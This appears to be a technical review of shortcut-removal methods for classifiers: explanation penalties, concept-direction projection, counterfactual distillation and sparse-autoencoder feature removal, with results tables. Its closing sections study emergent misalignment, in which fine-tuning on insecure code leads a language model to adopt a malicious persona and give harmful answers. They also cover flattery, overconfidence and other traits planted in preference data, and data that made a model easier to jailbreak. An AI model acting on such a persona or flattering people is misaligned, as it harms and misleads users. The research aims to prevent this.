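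Rieger and colleagues' clinical test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a colourful patch next to them, and none of the cancers did. On test images without patches, their penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Removing the images with patches from the training data gave 0.88, so their penalty was only slightly better than this much simpler fix. The gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, but it needs so much memory that they could not try many settings.

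Software made the masks by dividing each photograph into segments and marking those whose colour differed from typical Caucasian skin. This saved a great deal of manual labour, but the method would presumably make more mistakes on darker skin, where the penalty could then suppress attribution to the skin itself.

### Changing the masked pixels during training

Heo and colleagues train the model to give the same answer when an irrelevant patch changes. This is what the explanation penalties are meant to achieve, but their method does it without using explanations. During training, it searches for the change to the masked pixels that most increases the prediction loss, and adds the resulting loss to the total. They compared the method with the explanation penalties by worst-group accuracy. The digit task was a harder version of the earlier one, with the shortcut filling half of each image.

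| Training method | Digits | Leaf disease | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Worst-case changes to masked pixels | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The combination did best on two of the three problems. Worst-case changes are hard to find when thousands of masked pixels each reveal the answer, and the gradient penalty helps because it acts on all the masked pixels at once. Contextual decomposition did worse than in its original tests, perhaps because Heo and colleagues used different networks and measures, so it is still unclear whether it works better than the gradient penalty.

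The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign skin lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but it seriously reduced the share of cancers that the network recognised, from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method recognised 70.4% of cancers. Part of the fall may come from the threshold for calling a lesion cancerous. An ordinary network can treat the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer, so a network that ignores patches will call fewer lesions cancerous at the same threshold. Developers would need to adjust the threshold before using the network for screening.

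*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to the largest gradient in a region around each example. In the tag example, the gradient is zero at t = 0 but 0.54 at t = 0.1, so this penalty would detect the tag's effect. The method made about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, and worked with masks on only 20% of the training examples.

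In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026), supervising the explanations of networks that process graphs generally made them more accurate on data without the shortcut. When software chose which examples an expert should annotate, the networks could reach similar accuracy with significantly fewer annotations.

### Better heatmaps without better predictions

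Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) gave an early warning in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They had expected a network that generalises well to also have heatmaps in the right place, and tested this on two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart. For training, they took 90% of the patients with the condition from one image collection and 10% from another, then reversed these shares for testing. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back or back to front.

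Masks marked the relevant part of each image. For enlarged hearts, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges, and for pneumonia it was a box around the affected area. To score a heatmap, the researchers selected its brightest pixels, taking as many as the mask contained. They then divided the area shared by the selection and the mask by the total area the two covered. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

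| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffling the pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matching activations with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask, a gradient penalty | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

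For pneumonia, the network with the best heatmaps ranked patients no better than chance, and the network with the highest AUC had slightly worse heatmaps than the ordinary network. For enlarged hearts, shuffling the outside pixels gave the highest AUC but did not improve the overlap. On a third dataset, of simple computer-generated shapes, overlap and AUC rose together, as the researchers had originally expected. A method that works on such shapes may therefore fail on X-rays.

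When the training data had no shortcut, the gradient penalties left the AUC almost unchanged, but matching activations lowered it from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. A developer who wrongly suspects a shortcut could therefore make a model much worse by matching activations.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes from the area inside the masks, which the network is permitted to use. A network can learn a filter there that also responds to something outside the area, and the area itself can contain a shortcut. They caution that their samples were small and their shifts extreme. They also tuned every method on validation data with the reversed correlation, which developers rarely have, so the AUCs may be better than a hospital could expect.

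### A test of four outcomes

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured accuracy, reliance on the shortcut, plausibility and fidelity in the same models. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to sort the items into ten classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. Depending on the version of the dataset, it matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. Another version had no shortcut. The networks were a ResNet18 (a standard convolutional network) trained from scratch and a vision transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs.

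They compared four objectives, each using an outline of the clothing as its mask. The first two change the network's input, and the other two act on a gradient heatmap.

| Objective | Term added to the prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Log loss on a copy of the image that shows only the clothing |
| Uncertainty | Distance from equal probabilities for all classes when the clothing is covered |
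| Invariance | Share of the heatmap that lies outside the clothing |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the outline |

They tried five values of λ for each objective and kept the one with the highest accuracy on test images where the shortcut was random. The reported gains were measured on the same images, so they are probably slightly too high, which matters more for the smaller gains. They also combined all four objectives, using the λ already chosen for each.

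Without any of these objectives, the networks learned the shortcuts. As the correlation in the training data became stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same correlation and fell on those with a random shortcut. The sufficiency objective raised accuracy on the random-shortcut images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two heatmap objectives raised it by at most 1.6 points on average, and the uncertainty objective rarely helped. None of the objectives made a notable difference when the training data had no shortcut, and the gains were small when the correlation was weak. Combining the objectives did not produce the sum of their separate gains. The transformer had less room for improvement but showed the same general pattern.

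To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on images showing only the clothing and on images showing only the shortcut:

Φ = accuracy with clothing only − accuracy with shortcut only

A network that scores 70% on the first and 40% on the second has Φ = 30 points. The sufficiency objective most reliably made the networks rely more on the clothing, especially for the coloured square and for backgrounds with a strong correlation. The heatmap objectives had smaller and less consistent effects.

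The order was reversed for plausibility, which the researchers measured as the share of total attribution that fell inside the clothing, using six explanation methods. Invariance and alignment raised this share by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency had a smaller effect. The improvement was clearest in gradient-based heatmaps, like those used in training, and weaker in SHAP and other methods that hide parts of the image. If the networks had simply switched to using the clothing, we would expect the improvement to be more even across methods.

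### Fidelity after retraining

A heatmap over the clothing is plausible, but it has high fidelity only if the network actually uses the clothing. To test fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels from each image in steps, once starting with those that the heatmap ranked highest and once starting with the lowest:

DDS = Σi (Li − Mi) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

DDS stands for decaying degradation score, and n is the number of steps. Mi is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps of removing the highest-ranked pixels, and 0 if it doesn't. Li is the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. A faithful heatmap scores high because removing the highest-ranked pixels soon changes the answer, while removing the lowest-ranked pixels does not. The last factor gives the early steps more weight.

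Invariance and alignment raised the fidelity of some gradient heatmaps, but much less consistently than they raised plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered fidelity in the convolutional network. When background and class were 95% correlated, it raised accuracy and made the model rely more on the clothing, but lowered fidelity for all six explanation methods.

For the coloured square at 95%, the combined objective raised accuracy with a random shortcut, increased the network's reliance on the clothing and moved the heatmaps towards the clothing, but it lowered fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues think that the heatmaps moved further than the behaviour did, and so no longer showed how much the network still depended on the square. A fall in fidelity therefore does not prove that a repair failed. An untreated network can score higher while relying on the square, because its heatmap correctly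 highlights it.

### When the heatmap becomes the target

Under the invariance objective, a heatmap can improve while the shortcut keeps its effect, because the objective measures the share of attribution outside the clothing rather than the amount. Suppose the gradients add up to 1 on the square and 1 on the clothing, so half of the attribution is in the wrong place. If training makes the network three times as sensitive to tiny changes in the clothing, the share on the square falls to 25%, although the network responds to the square as before. Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A heatmap over the clothing is some evidence that the network uses the clothing, but it is much weaker evidence after training has rewarded the network for producing such a heatmap.

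Sufficiency is harder to satisfy in this way. A copy of the image that shows only the clothing has no square in it, so the network has to identify the item from the clothing to reduce the loss. But this works only if the mask separates the shortcut from the evidence. A tint covers both the clothing and the background, so it remains in the copy, and sufficiency's gains on tinted images were weaker and less consistent. The heatmap objectives have the same problem, because they count attribution to tinted clothing as correct. A penalty on a concept direction inside the network needs no mask and may suit cues like tints better.

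Masks drawn on medical images can also fail to exclude a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues' glaucoma networks apparently responded to the size of the optic disc, which lies inside any mask a doctor would draw for that diagnosis. A penalty that pushed attribution into the disc would have let the networks keep using this shortcut.

Dembinsky and colleagues argue that explanation penalties, even those on heatmaps, can still be useful when the target reflects how the data came about. Their example is a network that locates the tips of cracks, for which other researchers derived the target explanation from the physical stress field around the tip. That target specifies how strong the evidence should be at each point, whereas an outline of an object shows only where it should be. Doctors can seldom specify a target in that much detail, although they can often name a tag or a ruler that should have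 no influence. The comparison used artificial images and only one type of gradient heatmap during training, so other penalties might change behaviour more than these did.

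## Removing a concept inside the network and adding counterfactual examples

Developers can't remove some shortcuts by deleting a column or masking a region. A tint, for example, covers the evidence as well as the background, and masking a cell's size would mean masking the cell itself. If developers can collect images with and without such a cue, they can look for how the network's activations represent it, then remove that representation or penalise the network for using it. Alternatively, they can generate training images in which the cue no longer matches the class.

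### Projecting out a concept direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that start from a concept direction, a vector that researchers also use to detect shortcuts. Developers split the network at one layer. The first part turns an image into a list of activations, a, and the second turns the activations into a prediction. Developers then compute the cue's concept direction, v, and scale it to length 1.

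Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then inserts an extra step at the split:

h(a) = a − (vᵀa)v + (vᵀz)v

Here z is the average activation of the images without the cue, and vᵀa measures how far an image's activations extend along v. The step subtracts this amount and adds back the average amount for images without the cue. Every image then has the same value along v, so the later layers can't use that value to tell the classes apart.

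Suppose the layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the clean average along v is 1. A tinted X-ray has activations (3, 4), so vᵀa is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The step subtracts 4v and leaves (0.6, 0.8). The step also changes clean images. If the first unit also responds to fluid around the lungs, an untinted X-ray of a sick patient might have activations (3, 0.25), so vᵀa is 2. The step subtracts v, and the first unit falls from 3 to 2.4, which removes some of the evidence of disease. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". The step avoids it only if v is at right angles to the directions that carry real evidence.

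A reactive version of P-ClArC limits the damage by applying the projection only to images that meet a condition, such as containing the cue according to the concept direction. Delzer and Bender point out that the ordinary version applies the same projection to every class, although a concept can be spurious for one class and legitimate for another. They also note that developers who retrain the network afterwards have to freeze the layers before the projection, because otherwise retraining could shift the cue to a new direction.

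*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also describes the opposite approach of adding the cue to every image and retraining the network, so that the cue no longer distinguishes the classes. On ImageNet photographs, adding the cue to the pixels seemed to work for some very prominent cues but had no clear effect for others. In many pictures of jigsaw puzzles, the spurious pattern was the only sign of the class, so adding it to other pictures badly confused the model.

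### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations as they are and retrains the network with an extra term in the loss:

L = log loss + λ ( ∇a[ m · f(a) ] · v )²

f(a) is the list of class scores and m is a list of weights, one for each class. Setting a weight to zero exempts that class, so the network can keep using a concept where it is legitimate. For a single class with a weight of 1, the term in brackets is the sensitivity S behind the TCAV score. In the earlier two-unit example S was 0.14, which gives a penalty of about 0.02λ.

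This method applies the input-gradient penalty at a layer inside the network. It measures sensitivity to one direction in that layer rather than to a set of pixels, so it can handle a tint or a change in brightness, and developers need only a yes-or-no label for each image. Like the earlier penalty, it measures the gradient only at the training examples, so it may also miss effects between them.

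### A medical test of detection and repair

Pahde and colleagues tested these methods, along with ways of finding the cues, on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). The images already contained likely shortcuts, such as rulers beside skin lesions and pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The researchers also added an artefact to some examples of one class in each dataset: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness, or static in the first second of one ECG lead.

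They found all of these cues, but no single method was best for all of them. Grouping ordinary heatmaps with SpRAy exposed the black circle, which is always in the same place. Skin images with rulers were scattered across the groups until the researchers applied SpRAy to attributions from a deeper layer. The brightness was hard to see in a map of the network's internal concepts but easy to find with SpRAy. Methods that look for unusual behaviour sometimes missed the timestamp and the static, because a shortcut that dominates a class isn't unusual within it.

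The researchers ranked images by a known cue's concept direction to find more images containing that cue. This generally worked better than ranking by a single unit, and it revealed rulers and pacemakers that nobody had labelled. Directions from layers near the output could pick out pacemakers, but those from earlier layers failed.

The table compares the repairs on a convolutional network (ResNet50). Each cell gives accuracy on images without the added artefact, then accuracy on images of every class with the artefact inserted.

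| Method | Skin, black circle | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87%, 28% | 97%, 62% | 81%, 44% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84%, 51% | 97%, 82% | Not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 86%, 76% | 97%, 96% | 82%, 79% |
| P-ClArC | 82%, 59% | 83%, 92% | 72%, 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87%, 60% | 97%, 92% | 81%, 76% |

RR-ClArC performed best when the artefact was present and barely reduced performance when it was absent. P-ClArC had the expected side effects, including a 14-point drop in performance on clean endoscopy images. The reactive version avoided these side effects. The researchers could not use the input-gradient penalty for brightness because brightness has no specific location to mask.

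The explanations did not always match these results. On endoscopy images, the timestamp's share of the heatmap was 18% after P-ClArC and 34% after RR-ClArC, although RR-ClArC gave higher accuracy on images with a timestamp. On X-rays, P-ClArC hardly changed the TCAV score for brightness but raised accuracy on brightened images from 44% to 76%. RR-ClArC brought that TCAV score to its ideal value, but this is weak evidence because its penalty acts on almost the same quantity.

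All the repairs in the table target artefacts that the researchers had inserted, each in a single class. The researchers knew exactly which images contained an artefact, so the results are probably better than a hospital could expect with rulers or pacemakers.

### Counterfactual images as training data

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs neither a concept direction nor group labels. Suppose that a network is supposed to recognise smiling faces, but most smiling faces in the training data have a bold watermark and most of the others a faint one. The method has four steps:

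1. Software takes a training image, such as an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, and changes it just enough for the network to predict "smiling".
2. A teacher, who could be a person or another model, looks at the original and the changed image. If the face now smiles, the flip is true. If only the watermark has become bolder, the flip is false.
3. The software adds each false flip to the training data with its original label, here "not smiling".
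4. Developers retrain the network on the enlarged dataset and, if necessary, repeat the process.

The added picture shows an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination the training data lacked. The method can therefore work even when the cue and the class are perfectly correlated, whereas ClArC needs real examples of at least one class both with and without the cue. The teacher only has to know what a smile is and doesn't have to suspect the watermark.

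*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method and also added true flips, with their new labels. Delzer and Bender discard these flips because they usually belong to combinations that are already common.

The ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut, so developers need another way to choose a model. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) uses feedback accuracy, which is the share of validation-image flips that the teacher accepts as true. This share should rise as the network stops relying on the watermark. However, it could also rise if the generator became worse at finding the watermark, so it depends on the generator's quality.

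The generator has a large effect on the results. Bender and colleagues use one built on a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. It is designed to change one feature at a time and, when it makes several counterfactuals of an image, to change a different feature in each. With this generator, CFKD raised average-group accuracy on tissue images from 55.3% to 78.7%. With three older generators, accuracy was between 48.4% and 55.3%, so none of them improved it.

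The teacher's judgement also matters. On simple images of coloured squares, a person, a model and a program that checked which region had changed were all useful teachers. When the teacher answered at random, the network did no better than guessing, so the benefit does not come just from having more images.

### Two baselines without explanations

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD and the two main ClArC methods with two popular repairs that use group labels but no explanations. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with a weighted sum over the groups:

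L = Σg wg ( Lg + C/√ng )

Lg is the average loss in group g, ng is the number of examples in it, and C is a constant. During training, the weight wg grows for groups with a high loss. The added term gives small groups extra priority. It is 0.35C for a group of eight images and 0.05C for a group of 392. A large network can memorise the eight images, so Group DRO also needs a strong penalty on parameter size or early stopping.

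Last-layer reweighting, also called Deep Feature Reweighting, assumes that the network already extracts the right features but gives the shortcut too much weight in its final layer. Developers therefore retrain only that layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of images from every group, preferably images the network has not seen before.

### Five datasets with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender wanted to reproduce the conditions of medical projects, in which data are scarce and shortcuts can be strong. They used five image datasets:

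| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of a watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early or a later stage? | Size of the follicle |

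They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, both with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images. The four groups formed by class and shortcut had 392, 8, 8 and 392 training images, and each minority group had two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was rare in one class and evenly split in the other, so there was only one minority group. The Follicles dataset was too small to resample, so they kept all 1,507 images. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

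They trained one ResNet-18 on each of the nine resulting datasets and applied every repair method to each network. The table gives average-group accuracy on test images for six of the nine datasets. Every method except CFKD was given the correct group labels.

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
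| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and came second on two. It was the only method that clearly helped on the Blond data, where the shortcut is a complex combination of features such as make-up, beard and hairstyle. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%.

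CFKD looks less dominant on worst-group accuracy. It reached 45.9% on symmetric Camelyon17, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC, and 66.7% on Follicles, compared with 70.8% for last-layer reweighting. Its 1.2-point lead in average-group accuracy on Follicles is too small to show that it is better, because the test set had only about 150 images and changing one or two predictions in a small group could reverse the lead.

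On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average-group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong. P-ClArC was usually less effective than CFKD or RR-ClArC, but it was the only explanation-based method that raised average-group accuracy on all nine datasets. Retraining with P-ClArC usually took one or two minutes, while CFKD required the most computation of the methods compared.

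### Group labels from SpRAy

Hospitals rarely have labels for a shortcut they have just discovered. Delzer and Bender tested what happens without correct labels by using SpRAy to group the images by the network's apparent strategy and treating the groups as labels. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they usually drew the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps.

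SpRAy worked well on Squares. On four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond, it gave no labels good enough to use. Even on the other five, some of its groups were inaccurate. In the Smiling data, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy grouped as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged in that group.

On the five datasets with usable labels, each of the four methods that need labels ran once with the correct labels and once with SpRAy's. Compared with the correct labels, SpRAy's lowered average-group accuracy in 14 of the 20 comparisons, raised it in five and left it unchanged in one. Across all 20, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The largest drops were for RR-ClArC, from 68.7% to 57.0% on Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles. The Follicles result is below the network's 72.5% before any repair.

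In some of its failures, SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that the researchers had not intended to create. It separated Camelyon17 images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and Blond images by background colour, but there were no labels to check these features against. A developer who didn't already know the intended shortcut might have corrected the wrong one.

### Choosing a model with two images per group

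Some of the improvements with SpRAy's labels are hard to explain except as luck. For example, P-ClArC scored 1.7 points higher on Follicles even though the labels were often wrong. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the validation data, which they used to choose the settings and training length for every method except CFKD.

If a minority group has only two validation images, a network's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose that there are two such groups, and that a developer tries 100 settings, each producing a network whose true accuracy is 40% in both groups. The chance that a given network classifies all four minority images correctly is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. If the results were independent, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of the 100 networks classified all four correctly, and the developer would probably select that network as an excellent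 repair.

Poor tuning affects methods with many settings the most. For RR-ClArC, the researchers had to choose a layer, a way of computing the direction, a form of the penalty, and a strength between 0.1 and 10 million. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing among RR-ClArC's best candidates by validation accuracy worked about as well as choosing at random. Even with correct labels, the P-ClArC model they selected for Follicles scored 76.6% in testing, while one that differed only in how they computed the direction would have scored 81.1%. The table's results therefore reflect poor tuning as well as the methods themselves, and some of the methods could do better with more validation data.

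### An oracle in place of the teacher

CFKD did not receive group labels, but Delzer and Bender gave it another advantage by replacing the human teacher with an oracle, a model trained for the same task on a version of the data in which all groups were the same size. A hospital with such data could train its diagnostic model on them and would have no shortcut to repair. A human teacher would also tire, since judging 4,000 pairs (four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images) would take more than five hours at five seconds a pair.

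An expert could plausibly replace the oracle, but there is little evidence for this. Bender and colleagues report results with a human teacher only on Squares, where anyone can see whether the small square has changed. A pathologist would have to say whether a generated patch of tissue contains cancer, and nobody has a correct answer to check that judgement against.

The comparison also put last-layer reweighting at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers took its balanced set from images that the network had already been trained on. For most datasets this set had only 32 images, and the network usually classified them all correctly before the repair, so reweighting had almost no errors to learn from. On Follicles, where the set had 372 images and the network started at 81.6% accuracy, reweighting nearly matched CFKD. The researchers also applied Group DRO to networks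 that were already trained, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

Bender helped to create CFKD, and both people who wrote the comparison also worked on the 2025 paper that promotes it. The two papers report the same CFKD scores on the five datasets they share, but their scores for reweighting differ on four of the five. On Follicles, reweighting scores 73.3% in the 2025 paper, more than ten points behind CFKD, and 82.7% in the later comparison. This suggests that the later paper treated reweighting fairly, but it also shows how much a baseline's score depends on how carefully researchers set it up. No independent team has repeated the comparison yet.

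The advantage may also be smaller for networks that start from better features. Bender and colleagues applied CFKD to UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images. On Camelyon17, CFKD improved average-group accuracy by 23.4 points for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but by only 4.6 points for a simple classifier on top of UNI and by 2.7 points when they fine-tuned UNI itself. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) adapts CFKD to networks like UNI, with a new generator and a "pre-clustered" teacher that can replace a person or an oracle on large datasets.

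### Removing features from a text classifier

In a language model, a single concept direction may mix several ideas. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by rewriting the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set:

a ≈ b + Σi fi vi

Each vi is a fixed direction, fi is the strength of that feature for the current word, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for accurately reproducing a while keeping the total strength of the features low. Many of the resulting features respond to something people can recognise, such as female names.

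*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) uses these features in a method called SHIFT. SHIFT first estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's predictions by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient. A person then inspects the important features one at a time, looking at the texts that activate each one most and the words that it makes more likely. SHIFT zeroes the features that the person judges irrelevant, and developers can then retrain the classifier.

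The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier, built on the very small language model Pythia-70M, that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels didn't show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. The software found 67 features that were important to the classifier's answers, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. The table shows how often each classifier's answers matched the person's profession and gender on a balanced test set. A 50% match for gender means the classifier did not rely on it.

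| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the 55 features that most affect gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without the 55 neurons that most affect gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

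SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. Although the retraining used the original biased data, the classifier did not start relying on gender again. Choosing features by hand worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender, a method that requires balanced data. Removing individual neurons was much less effective, and people could interpret almost none of them.

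The researchers had created the shortcut themselves, so they judged the 67 features with gender in mind. Someone who didn't suspect gender might have kept more of them. The method also needs sparse autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of compute to train, and it can't remove anything that the autoencoders fail to capture.

Later studies replaced the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to filter the features and found that removing the selected ones also improved a biased classifier built on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Results with and without the filter were strongly correlated (r = 0.81), so the language model's judgement may have added little on this task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reduced the reliance on gender further with autoencoders specialised for the subject. But it chose the features by their measured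 effect on balanced data, which gives up SHIFT's main advantage.

### Removing directions while a language model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning a shortcut, whereas P-ClArC and SHIFT change a model that has already learned one. Developers find directions in the activations, either with a sparse autoencoder or by identifying those along which the activations vary most, and people decide which ones are unwanted. Every time the model processes a text during fine-tuning, but not afterward, the software subtracts the activations' component along the unwanted directions.

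The main test of concept ablation fine-tuning was on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adopting a malicious persona can act as a shortcut during training, because such a persona would explain the insecure code. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the method reduced harmful answers about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cautions that people have to interpret the features separately for each model, and that nobody has tested the method across a wider range of model families and sizes.

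It has been less successful on another problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models whose activations reveal the narrow subject of their fine-tuning. Subtracting the relevant component at the middle layer reduced this bias modestly, but it remained substantial in every model.

How developers suppress the direction can determine whether the method helps or harms. Suppose the fine-tuning data favour a value of 1 along the persona direction, and the model starts at 0. If the software removes the component completely, changing it at that layer does not affect the loss, so training does not push it away from 0. If the software instead subtracts a fixed 3, the model can reduce its loss by learning to produce 4, and it will keep producing 4 when the subtraction stops. Adding 1 during training lets the model fit the data while staying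 at 0.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites results from Drake and Eberstadt that fit this pattern. Removing the component lowered the share of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Steering the model away from the persona during training raised the share from about 24% to about 51%, while steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it. There was only one such steering experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

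Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for unwanted concepts before training begins. Their data consist of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, from which a language model learns what people like. The software compares the sparse-autoencoder features of the two sets and lists those that differ significantly, and a person marks the ones that the model should not learn. One way to act on this list is to change the reward r for an answer:

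r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept. If two answers are equally useful but the more flattering one has a reward of 3 and a flattery score of 2, while the plainer one has 2 and 0, a λ of 0.5 gives both a reward of 2. The model then gains nothing from flattery. Developers can also steer the model towards the concept during training, ask for the concept in a temporary prompt, or filter the data.

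To test these options, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness in the answers to 5% of the prompts in Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. All four options substantially reduced the traits, although filtering out individual words was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer. Using the method, they also found that training on the original Dolci preference data, with nothing planted, made it easier to get a model to break its safety rules.
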